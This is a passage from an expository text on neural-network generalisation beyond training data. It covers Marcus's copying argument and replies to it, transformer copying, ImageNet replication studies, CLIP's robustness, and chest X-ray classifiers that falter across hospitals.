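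"Boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", for example as the subject of "eat" and "give", so training produced similar patterns in the hidden layer for all four words. The network had learned that words with this pattern could follow "talks to", so it predicted that "boy" could too. This showed that a network can fill some gaps in its data without any explicit rule, but it was not a counterexample to Marcus's derivation, because all of the words were familiar.

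With further training on the same kind of sentences, the network stopped predicting "boy" in that position. Elman considered this useful because some gaps in a language are real. English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice", and a learner can infer this only from what it never hears. Marcus had reported a similar reversal and considered it a fault. His network first predicted "Susan" and "Mary" about equally after "John blickets". After more training on "John blickets Susan" alone, its prediction of "Mary" fell, whereas a person would still accept both sentences.

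Both results come from the same process. Whenever the network predicts a word that does not come next, training lowers that prediction, whether the word was impossible there or merely absent from the sample. More varied data can help. Elman trained 22 networks for the same number of steps on collections of between 20 and 5,000 sentences, and the networks trained on larger collections made more grammatical predictions. This was true even for six words that occurred equally often in every collection, because the networks had learned more about other words of the same type.

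Copying requires more than this. In Elman's test, several words were acceptable, so the network only had to place "boy" in the right group. To complete "a blicket is a", it has to produce the exact word "blicket".

### Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Marcus and his colleagues also tested whether infants could learn abstract patterns. They played seven-month-olds sequences such as "ga ti ga" or "ga ti ti", then sequences of new syllables. The infants paid more attention when the new syllables followed the unfamiliar pattern, and Marcus took this as evidence that they had learned a rule with variables. James McClelland and David Plaut disagreed. According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021), they accepted that generalisation depends on overlapping patterns of activity somewhere in the network, but denied that the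 raw input has to share features with the training data.

An infant's hearing might register whether each syllable matches the one before. "Ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe" would then both produce "different, same", although they share no syllables. A network that receives this information can learn the pattern from one and apply it to the other. But something must already detect that two unfamiliar syllables match, and Marcus said such networks could not learn that relation. Infants might be born with this ability or learn it from months of listening, and the experiment cannot show which.

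Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, worked out more precisely when overlap is necessary. Their learner has to rate two-letter words as good if the letters match, as in AA, and bad if they differ, as in AG. No training word contains Y or Z, and they ask whether the learner will rate YY above YZ.

Let L(D, w) be the score that the learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be an operation that swaps Y and Z whenever either is the second letter of a word, so that it turns YY into YZ. Applying τ to the training data changes nothing, so τ(D) = D. Suppose also that the learner treats letters alike, in the sense that applying τ to both the training data and the test word never changes the score. Then

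L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY)

and the learner cannot rate one above the other. Brugiapaglia and colleagues showed that ordinary networks treat letters alike in this sense when each letter has its own input unit. Because training begins with random weights, the scores in a single run may differ by luck, but over many runs they follow the same distribution.

Tupper and Shahriari (2016) had proved an earlier version in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* and tested it on networks with one, two and three hidden layers. When each letter had its own unit, the networks gave the familiar word AA a score close to 1. They gave YY and ZZ around 0.3, no better than the mixed pairs, and adding layers made no difference.

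Brugiapaglia and colleagues then compared three ways of encoding letters, running each experiment 40 times. The networks failed when each letter had its own unit, as the theorem predicts. In the second encoding, each letter was a random list of 26 numbers at right angles to the list for every other letter. No input was silent throughout training, but the networks still could not tell YY from YZ. Marcus's silent input is therefore only one cause of the failure, which also occurs when familiar and unfamiliar letters have zero similarity by the measure the previous section used for emails in the spam filter.

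In the third encoding, each letter switched on three of 26 units chosen at random, so different letters often shared units. The networks now rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though the ratings were still far from the correct values of 1 and 0. This does not contradict Marcus, because YY was usually inside the training space. The chance that none of the 24 training letters used a particular unit is (23/26)²⁴, or about 5%, so in roughly 85% of runs, training had activated all three of Y's units. The new encoding helped mostly because the new letters shared units with letters the networks had already seen.

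### Sharing weights between digits

Mitchell and Bowers questioned another of Marcus's premises, that a network has to train each connection separately. They used a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition. It applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns to detect a dog's ear in one corner of a picture, it can detect the same ear in any other corner.

In the simplest version of the copying task, each output is w times the matching input, and all positions share the same w. Training on the first four digits of five-digit even numbers is enough to set w to 1. The fifth digit uses the same weight, so the network can copy a final 1 even though every training number ended in 0.

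Mitchell and Bowers trained two networks to copy the 16 even five-digit binary numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones. Neither network had a hidden layer, and the only difference was that one, the convolutional network, shared its weights between positions. Averaged over 100 runs, the convolutional network copied all of the odd numbers correctly, while the ordinary network copied 12%, presumably because of lucky starting weights.

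They solved the infants' task in a similar way, by sharing weights between words instead of positions. The network recorded where each word occurred in the sequence. "Wo fe wo" gives 1, 0, 1 for "wo", just as "ga ti ga" does for "ga", and the same weights processed both. The network classified every sequence of new words correctly, while a version without shared weights scored 45%, about the same as guessing.

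These results disprove the general claim that networks need overlapping features, but they support Marcus's explanation of why ordinary networks fail. He had considered a device that passes the digits one at a time through a single connection. He agreed that it would copy any number, but argued that it carried out the instruction "repeat for each digit: copy it", and so was a symbolic program built from network parts. A convolutional network does much the same thing to all the digits at once. Whether it is an alternative to rules with variables or a way of implementing them depends largely on definitions.

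The engineers also had to know which weights to share. If the true rule had been "copy the first four digits and write 0", the training data would have been the same and the convolutional network would have been wrong on every odd number. Mitchell and Bowers noted that people depend on similar knowledge. If a five-digit number appeared as !h\*7@ and its copy as 8j?:y, with arbitrary symbols in a scrambled order, people would find it far harder to guess what to do with a symbol they had not seen.

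### Copying in transformers

Marcus's experiments predate the transformer, the network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. At each position in the text, its attention layers mix in information from other positions, with more weight on those the network scores as more relevant. The same learned parameters control this process at every position, so a transformer, like a convolutional network, does not have to learn copying separately for each one.

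In the earlier example, "a blicket is a", a language model would probably split "blicket" into familiar pieces, perhaps "bl", "ick" and "et". To continue the sentence, it can find the earlier "a" and copy the token that came after it. Suppose the attention layer takes 90% of its mixture from "bl" and 10% from "is", and that the two embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles. The mixture then matches "bl" with a strength of 0.9 and "is" with 0.1, so the model outputs "bl". It can produce "ick" and "et" in the same way, so it can complete the word even if "blicket" never appeared in training.

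Marcus's derivation therefore doesn't rule out a transformer copying new words made of familiar pieces. It still applies to a token that never occurs in training. Such a token's embedding keeps its starting value, and training keeps lowering the token's score as an output because it is never the right answer. Some transformers also learn a separate list of numbers for each position, and the lists for positions beyond the end of the longest training text are similarly left untrained.

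A transformer can copy in this way, but training may not produce the mechanism, and a model that has it may not use it whenever a rule calls for it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that language models learn what logical reasoning looks like without learning its rules. In their example, a model has learned that Paris is in France and France is in Europe. If it has no embedding for Kyoto, it cannot work out that Kyoto is in Asia, even if it has the facts about Japan.

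This is a fair description of systems that learn one embedding for each person or place in a database. It fits language models less well, because they can build an unfamiliar name from known tokens and a prompt can supply the missing facts. Rocha and colleagues limit the claim to systems that represent each item by numbers fitted to that item alone. They cite a network called ESBN as an exception. It stores its inputs in one column of a memory and abstract labels in another, and the part that learns the rule works only with the labels. It applied rules such as "same or different" almost perfectly to new items. A later section describes experiments on whether language models reason reliably.

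### Exact and fitted computation

Rocha and colleagues also argue that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. They call this match exactness at inference. For y = x², a program that multiplies x by itself is exact apart from rounding, but a network that approximates the curve with straight pieces is inexact even within its training range. If the pieces are 0.2 wide and meet the curve at their ends, each is off by 0.01 in the middle.

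The criterion applies to the finished system, not to how engineers found it, so they can use gradient descent in the search. Differentiable inductive logic programming, a method that Rocha and colleagues describe, uses training to adjust continuous weights over possible rules, then writes out the chosen rule and discards the network. A program it learned from the integers 0 to 6 worked on integers of any size.

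Small errors matter most when a system repeats a calculation. Suppose training leaves a copying network's shared weight at 0.95 instead of 1, which would copy exactly. One copy of the digit 1 comes out as 0.95, which rounds to 1. If the network makes 20 copies in a row, each from the last and without rounding, the result is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which rounds to 0.

The same example suggests that the criterion is too strict for some tasks. If the network rounds after every copy, the error never builds up and its answers stay correct indefinitely, even though its weight is still 0.95. Rocha and colleagues do not accept that rounding makes a fitted network exact, because it changes the form of the output and not the calculation behind it. But copying digits correctly only requires each error to stay smaller than the rounding margin. Quantities such as distance or temperature have no such margin,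 so the argument for the criterion is stronger for them.

Rocha and colleagues trained systems on the continuous function sin(x² + y²) at distances from 1 to 2.2 from the origin, then tested them at distances up to 4. A network built from sine functions had a training loss about 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's, depending on its starting weights. At the new distances, its error was still between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. A program that searched through possible formulas found the correct one.

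The search succeeded partly because sine was on its list of permitted operations. Without sine, the program returned a wrong formula, and the only sign of the error was a poorer fit to the training data. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and argue that it is general. In each successful network they examined, a person had supplied the structure that made it exact, as Mitchell and Bowers did when they chose which weights to share.

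### Redescribing what has been learned

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, a philosopher and a developmental psychologist, suggested in 1993 that children can supply some of this structure themselves. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers’ Innards and Connectionist Nets*, describes their theory, which they called representational redescription. In this theory, a child first learns a procedure well enough to succeed at a task. The child then recodes the procedure in a form whose parts can be used separately, and later in a form that the child can put into words. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that the neural networks of the time were good models of only the first stage.

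Some of their evidence came from children's drawings. Young children who can draw a person well may at first be able to carry out the procedure only as a whole. When an experimenter asks for a drawing of a man who does not exist, somewhat older children leave out a leg, and still older ones may swap an arm and a leg. In several areas that Karmiloff-Smith studied, children had a working procedure at three or four, could use its parts at about five, and could describe what they knew at around six or seven.

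In the copying network, redescription would mean noticing that nine sets of weights all do the same job, then applying it to the tenth digit. Ordinary training has no step for this, because it compares outputs with targets, and the tenth output already matches its target on every even number. Sharing weights gives the right result only because an engineer noticed the pattern first. Differentiable inductive logic programming comes closer, since it turns what it learns into a rule that other programs can use, but people still choose the language it writes the rule in.

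Clark and Karmiloff-Smith did not have a working model of redescription. One suggestion was to copy a trained network and remove the least useful units from the copy, which might leave a simpler version that could be adapted to other tasks. Abrahamsen found the idea promising but questioned whether children need new representations at all. A child who already has the concept of a leg might use it to find the part of the drawing procedure that produces the leg and skip that part. The child would then be using old knowledge in a new way without changing the knowledge itself.

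Abrahamsen also considered copying whole networks and retraining them for new tasks, but could not think of two tasks for which this would have an obvious advantage. This practice, called fine-tuning, is now routine, and the advantage is large when the tasks have much in common. But fine-tuning adjusts the copied weights with the same kind of gradient steps as before. If Marcus's network learned to copy even numbers, fine-tuning it on more even numbers would still not train it to output 1 as the last digit.

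## Image classifiers tested on newly collected photographs

Marcus's network failed on numbers that differed from its training data in an obvious way. Image classifiers also lose accuracy on new photographs that researchers have tried hard to match to the old ones. Most of the evidence involves ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, from goldfish to picket fences. For almost ten years researchers compared their classifiers on a further 50,000 ImageNet photographs, which they called the validation set but used as a test set.

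### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Like ImageNet's creators, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they kept to photographs uploaded in a similar period. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the photographs in grids of 48 that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Because the grids also contained some of the original test photographs, the researchers could choose ten new photographs per category whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

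Classifiers' accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a similar rebuild of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

Chance cannot explain losses of this size, because the margin of error on 10,000 photographs is about one point. Across the networks, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that researchers had reused the old set for years and picked networks that happened to suit its photographs. In that case, newer networks should have improved on the old set without improving much on the new one. Recht and colleagues noted that reuse might still have inflated every network's score by the same amount,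 which this comparison would not reveal.

Small differences in how test photographs are chosen can change accuracy substantially. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes three test sets drawn from the same pool of Flickr photographs, with every label checked. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set matched to the original's selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected as fitting the label, and 2.1 points higher on the photographs that workers selected most often. The choice among these rules, a data-cleaning decision that few people would think worth reporting, changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

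### A bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching did not work as intended, and illustrates the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The kept coins now match the first pile by this measure, but each will land heads only about five times in its next ten flips.

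Selection frequencies from ten workers are noisy in the same way. Most photographs in the raw Flickr pool are poor examples of their category, so if eight workers out of ten selected one, its score is more likely to be too high by chance than the same score for an ImageNet photograph. In a simple model, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended quality and the rest is like unfiltered Flickr. Here n is the number of workers per photograph, and α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. If α and β are both 2, the fraction is 10/14, or 71%, with ten workers and 91% with forty.

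Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each photograph again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the earlier measurements had been slightly higher for the new ones. After correcting for this discrepancy, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point loss in accuracy remained unexplained. Recht and colleagues' own data supported this explanation, because repeating the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten increased the loss from 12 to 14 points.

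Even the last 3.6 points may be partly an artefact. The correction ignores that some workers select more photographs than others, whatever the grid contains. Two groups of workers, several years apart, had also approved the original photographs, while only one group had approved the new ones. The correction explains where most of the loss comes from, but classifiers still get more photographs wrong in ImageNetV2 than in the original test set, even though the new photographs are correctly labelled.

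### People on both test sets

If the new photographs were simply harder, people should do worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of them studied the 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog, and then labelled 1,000 photographs from each set in shuffled order. About a fifth of ImageNet photographs, such as one of a desk with a laptop and a mouse on it, have more than one correct label, so any of those labels counted as correct.

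| Participant | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

None of the five people's scores changed by more than one point between the old and new photographs, while every classifier's score fell by at least five. The classifier FixRes beat two of the people on the old photographs and none of them on the new ones. Five people is a small sample, and three of them had reviewed the same photographs months earlier, but the two who had never seen them did equally well on both sets.

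This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' correction. Mechanical Turk workers decided quickly, for little money, whether to click on a photograph. A trained person with time to look can often identify an object in a photograph that such a worker did not select. Selection frequency can therefore account for most of the lost accuracy, even if sensitivity to it is a weakness that people do not share with the networks.

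### Chairs on their backs

People usually upload photographs they like, so chairs on Flickr tend to stand upright in rooms where chairs belong. A classifier can use these regularities as shortcuts, and ImageNetV2 would not expose this because its photographs also come from Flickr. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to remove these regularities. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app assigned each photograph a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, then drew a tilted box on the screen for the worker to line the object up with. For example, a worker might have to lay a chair on its back in a bathroom and photograph it from above. Workers took 95,824 photographs, and 50,000 of them passed the checks.

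ObjectNet covers 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, six well-known classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet. Training a classifier on some ObjectNet photographs helped only a little, which suggests the unfamiliar style of the photographs was not the only difficulty.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in how many objects its photographs show. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show several, and a classifier that names the table under the labelled teapot gets no credit. He drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 photographs and gave the classifiers only what was inside. This recovered 10 to 15 percentage points of the published loss in accuracy. For bananas, accuracy rose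 from 27% to 70%. A gap of perhaps 30 points remained, but the networks' shortcomings don't explain all of it, because Borji also found many photographs that people struggled to recognise.

### Accuracy on the line

Every classifier lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, but their ranking hardly changed. When each classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is plotted against its accuracy on the original ImageNet test set, the points lie close to a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) reported the same pattern in satellite images, wildlife camera photographs and several variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The pattern held across different network designs, training settings, training times and amounts of training data. The Ben-David bound does not predict this, because it allows the best classifier on the old distribution to become the worst on the new one.

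Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Give every photograph a difficulty and every classifier a skill, s, and suppose the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose σ² is 3 for both sets and the new photographs are harder by 0.8 on average. The number in brackets then falls by 0.8/2 = 0.4 for every classifier. One that scored Φ(1), or 84.1%, drops to Φ(0.6), or 72.6%. A better one that scored Φ(2), or 97.7%, drops to Φ(1.6), or 94.5%. On a graph whose axes show z instead of the percentage, all the classifiers lie exactly on a line.

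The better classifier's accuracy fell by 3 points and the other's by 11, although the new photographs were harder by the same amount for both. A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that a new classifier handles distribution shift better, because that classifier may only be more accurate in general.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two. They fitted a line to ordinary classifiers and defined a classifier's effective robustness as its height above that line, meaning its accuracy on the new set minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on the old set. For ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted is

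new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that scores 80% on the old set should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is the difference, 2.4 points. An engineer who raises a classifier's accuracy from 70% to 80% on the old set and from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new one has improved it, but its effective robustness is still zero.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Training a classifier to withstand artificial damage, such as added noise or blur, did little to improve its effective robustness on real photographs. Training on larger and more varied data helped, but not enough to close the gap. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *ODP-Bench* that no specialised training method had clearly beaten ordinary training under distribution shift.

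### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for some kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 pictures, and for Camelyon17, a set of microscope images for tumour detection. In such cases, high scores on familiar data are little help in choosing a classifier to use elsewhere.

The relation can even reverse, so that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Suppose a few training photographs have the wrong label, and a network fits them by giving a weight of 20 to an irrelevant detail, such as a faint colour cast. In ordinary photographs the cast has a strength of 0.01, so it changes the score by 0.2, which rarely affects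 the answer. A new camera with a cast of 0.3 changes the score by 6. If the networks that fit their training data most closely are also the best on familiar photographs, they may be the worst on photographs from the new camera. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but it means that the relation found on ImageNet may not hold for another task with messier labels.

### CLIP

The largest departure above the line came in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text, and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar for an image and its own text, and less similar for mismatched pairs.

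CLIP can classify photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. An engineer writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP chooses the caption whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy on the original test set.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
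| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, toys and so on) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The line predicts 64.4% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for both ResNet-101 and CLIP. ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line, and CLIP has an effective robustness of 5.7 points. The difference between the models is far larger on the other test sets, although ImageNet-A exaggerates it. The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a similar ResNet had misclassified them, so ResNet-101 was bound to do badly.

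Adapting CLIP to ImageNet reduced this advantage. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new final layer to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) partly remedied this by averaging each weight of the original CLIP with the same weight after fine-tuning. This improved accuracy on five shifted test sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and also raised ImageNet accuracy.

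The comparison is also flawed because ImageNet is in-distribution for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP, whose training data came from all over the web. CLIP may therefore be above the ImageNet line only because it was trained on a different distribution. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. When they predicted accuracy from several test sets, chosen to cover the training distributions of all the models, most of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models disappeared. CLIP is still far more accurate on sketches, but this result suggests that its accuracy there is about what one would expect from its performance on data like its training data.

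### Data or language

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of the amount of training data, its source, the use of language during training, the use of captions at test time, and the loss function.

To test whether language supervision made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for more than 450,000 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP models on the image-text pairs. These models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Networks that learned from a broader collection of Flickr images without the text were about as robust as CLIP models trained on the same collection. Changing the number of training images mostly moved a model along the line relating accuracy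 on the original and new test sets, not above it. They concluded that a more diverse training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

These experiments used far fewer images than OpenAI's, so language might matter more at a larger scale. Language also has an indirect role, because captions make it practical to train on hundreds of millions of images that nobody has labelled by hand.

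### Removing the images that resemble the test

If the training data explain the improvement, it might be because varied images lead a network to learn features that also work on kinds of picture it wasn't trained on. Or the training images taken from the web might include so many sketches, cartoons and chairs in unusual positions that the test sets are no longer out-of-distribution.

The simplest version of the second explanation is that CLIP's training data included the test images. Radford and colleagues searched for duplicates across 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed accuracy on a dataset by more than 0.1 percentage points. But CLIP could still have trained on images similar to those in the tests, such as thousands of other sketches of goldfish.

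In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) therefore also removed close matches. OpenAI had not published CLIP's training data, so they used LAION, a public collection of images and text from the web. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than the nearest ImageNet training photograph was. A CLIP model trained on the remaining data did worse on some of the test sets, but its overall accuracy stayed high, so close matches explain only part of CLIP's advantage.

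This procedure still leaves many sketches in the training data, because it removes only those too close to a particular test sketch. In a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed entire styles. They trained a classifier to tell natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings, paintings and sculptures, and used it to build one LAION subset of natural photographs and another of renditions. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on an equally large mixture of both. The paper concludes that web-scale training creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation.

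The two results fit together if coverage of a style matters more than closeness to individual images. A network that has trained on many sketches can recognise a new sketch unlike any of them, which is a useful ability, but in the terms of the earlier sections it is interpolation within a broad distribution. Recognising sketches after training only on photographs is a different ability, and CLIP has much less of it than its test scores suggest. (The weather section describes a similar experiment, in which researchers removed the strongest storms from a model's training data.)

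The word "illusion" doesn't fit all of the evidence. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and found that more varied styles improved accuracy even on a style missing from the training data. But when the training data included the test style for only some categories, the model could do worse on the other categories in that style than if the style had been missing entirely. It may, for instance, learn that sketches only show the few things it has seen sketched.

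### How often a concept appears

Training data also covers some categories better than others. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count. For example, if 1,000 images of a concept give 50% accuracy and 10,000 give 60%, reaching 70% would take about 100,000.

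Most concepts rarely appear on the web, so a model can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on most of them. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set of 290 rare concepts, such as particular species and aircraft, and models did much worse on it than on ImageNet.

Common concepts might be easier to recognise, in which case the counts would not be the cause. Udandarao and colleagues still found the pattern when they controlled for how similar the training and test images were, and when they used artificial data, so this explanation is less likely but still possible. The finding supports the view that CLIP depends on coverage, but it does not show that a model learns nothing transferable from common concepts. A model that had to learn each concept from scratch would presumably do even worse on the rare ones.

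### Predicting the loss in advance

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new photographs without labelling them. An engineer runs several networks on the old and new photographs and records how often each pair of networks gives the same answer. If the networks' accuracies on the two sets lie on a line, their rates of agreement tend to lie on nearly the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 80% of the old photographs and 60% of the new ones, and another pair on 90% and 75%. The line through those points is new = 1.5 × old − 60, so a network with 85% accuracy on the old photographs should get about 67.5% on the new ones.

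Other methods predict accuracy from a network's confidence. One, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar photographs above it equals the network's accuracy on those photographs. Suppose a network classifies 90% of familiar photographs correctly, and 90% of all familiar photographs have a confidence above 0.6. The threshold is then 0.6, and if 70% of new photographs are above it, the predicted accuracy on them is 70%. This works only if confidence falls as errors rise, and a network can be wrong with high confidence about unfamiliar inputs.

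Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods, including both of these, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most did well when a program had added noise, blur or similar damage to the pictures, which is how earlier papers had usually tested them. The methods generally failed on natural shifts, such as new places, backgrounds and groups of people, where an engineer would most need them to work.

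In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failure from a network's internal representations, using only images like those it was trained on. Just before its final layer, a classifier represents each image as a point in a space with many dimensions, so the images of one category form a cloud. They measured each cloud's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads, giving more weight to the points that matter most for separating the categories. A network that maps all dog images to nearly the same point can still tell dogs from cats, but it has discarded the differences between dogs.

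Researchers trained five network designs on CIFAR-10 with many settings. They then froze each network, fitted a new final layer to CIFAR-100, which has 100 other categories, and measured its accuracy. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ widely on CIFAR-100. Within each design, the correlation with CIFAR-100 accuracy was 0.68 to 0.95 for effective dimension, but only 0.12 to 0.76 for CIFAR-10 accuracy.

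Chou and colleagues also examined 20 ImageNet networks that the software library PyTorch distributes with two sets of weights each, an older set and a newer, more accurate one. They tested both sets on nine other tasks, such as recognising flowers or aircraft. The weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy did better only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Choosing by effective dimension and a related measure that Chou and colleagues call utility identified the better weights 73% of the time. The newer weights came from different training recipes, so the 37% result may reflect those recipes more than accuracy in general.

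In all of these tests, researchers gave each network a new final layer and labelled examples of the new categories. The results therefore show which networks have features worth reusing, whereas ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet measure how many mistakes an unchanged classifier makes on unfamiliar photographs of the categories it was trained on.

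## Chest X-ray classifiers used at another hospital

Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and the way they record diagnoses, so there is a distribution shift when a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays is used at another. Researchers have sometimes found the exact feature that makes an X-ray classifier fail, such as a metal token in the corner of the picture, whereas the cause is often hard to identify with ordinary photographs.

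### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

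Part of this difference was real, because most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The rest came from the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images, which counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility. The other two sources used a stricter standard. Moving between these hospitals combines label shift with some concept shift, as defined in the first section.

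Zech and colleagues evaluated their networks by AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
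| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained at NIH and at Mount Sinai each did worse at the other hospital. Their drops in performance in Indiana were too small to distinguish from chance, but the Indiana collection had only 39 images with pneumonia, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

In the last row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. The combined score is higher because a program can do well on that test largely by telling the hospitals apart, without using signs of disease in the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other images. If we randomly pair a pneumonia image with one of the others, there is a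 73% chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and a 25% chance that both are from the same hospital. A program that ranks patients only by hospital gets all of the first kind of pair right and half of the second, for an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program, and it scored 0.861.

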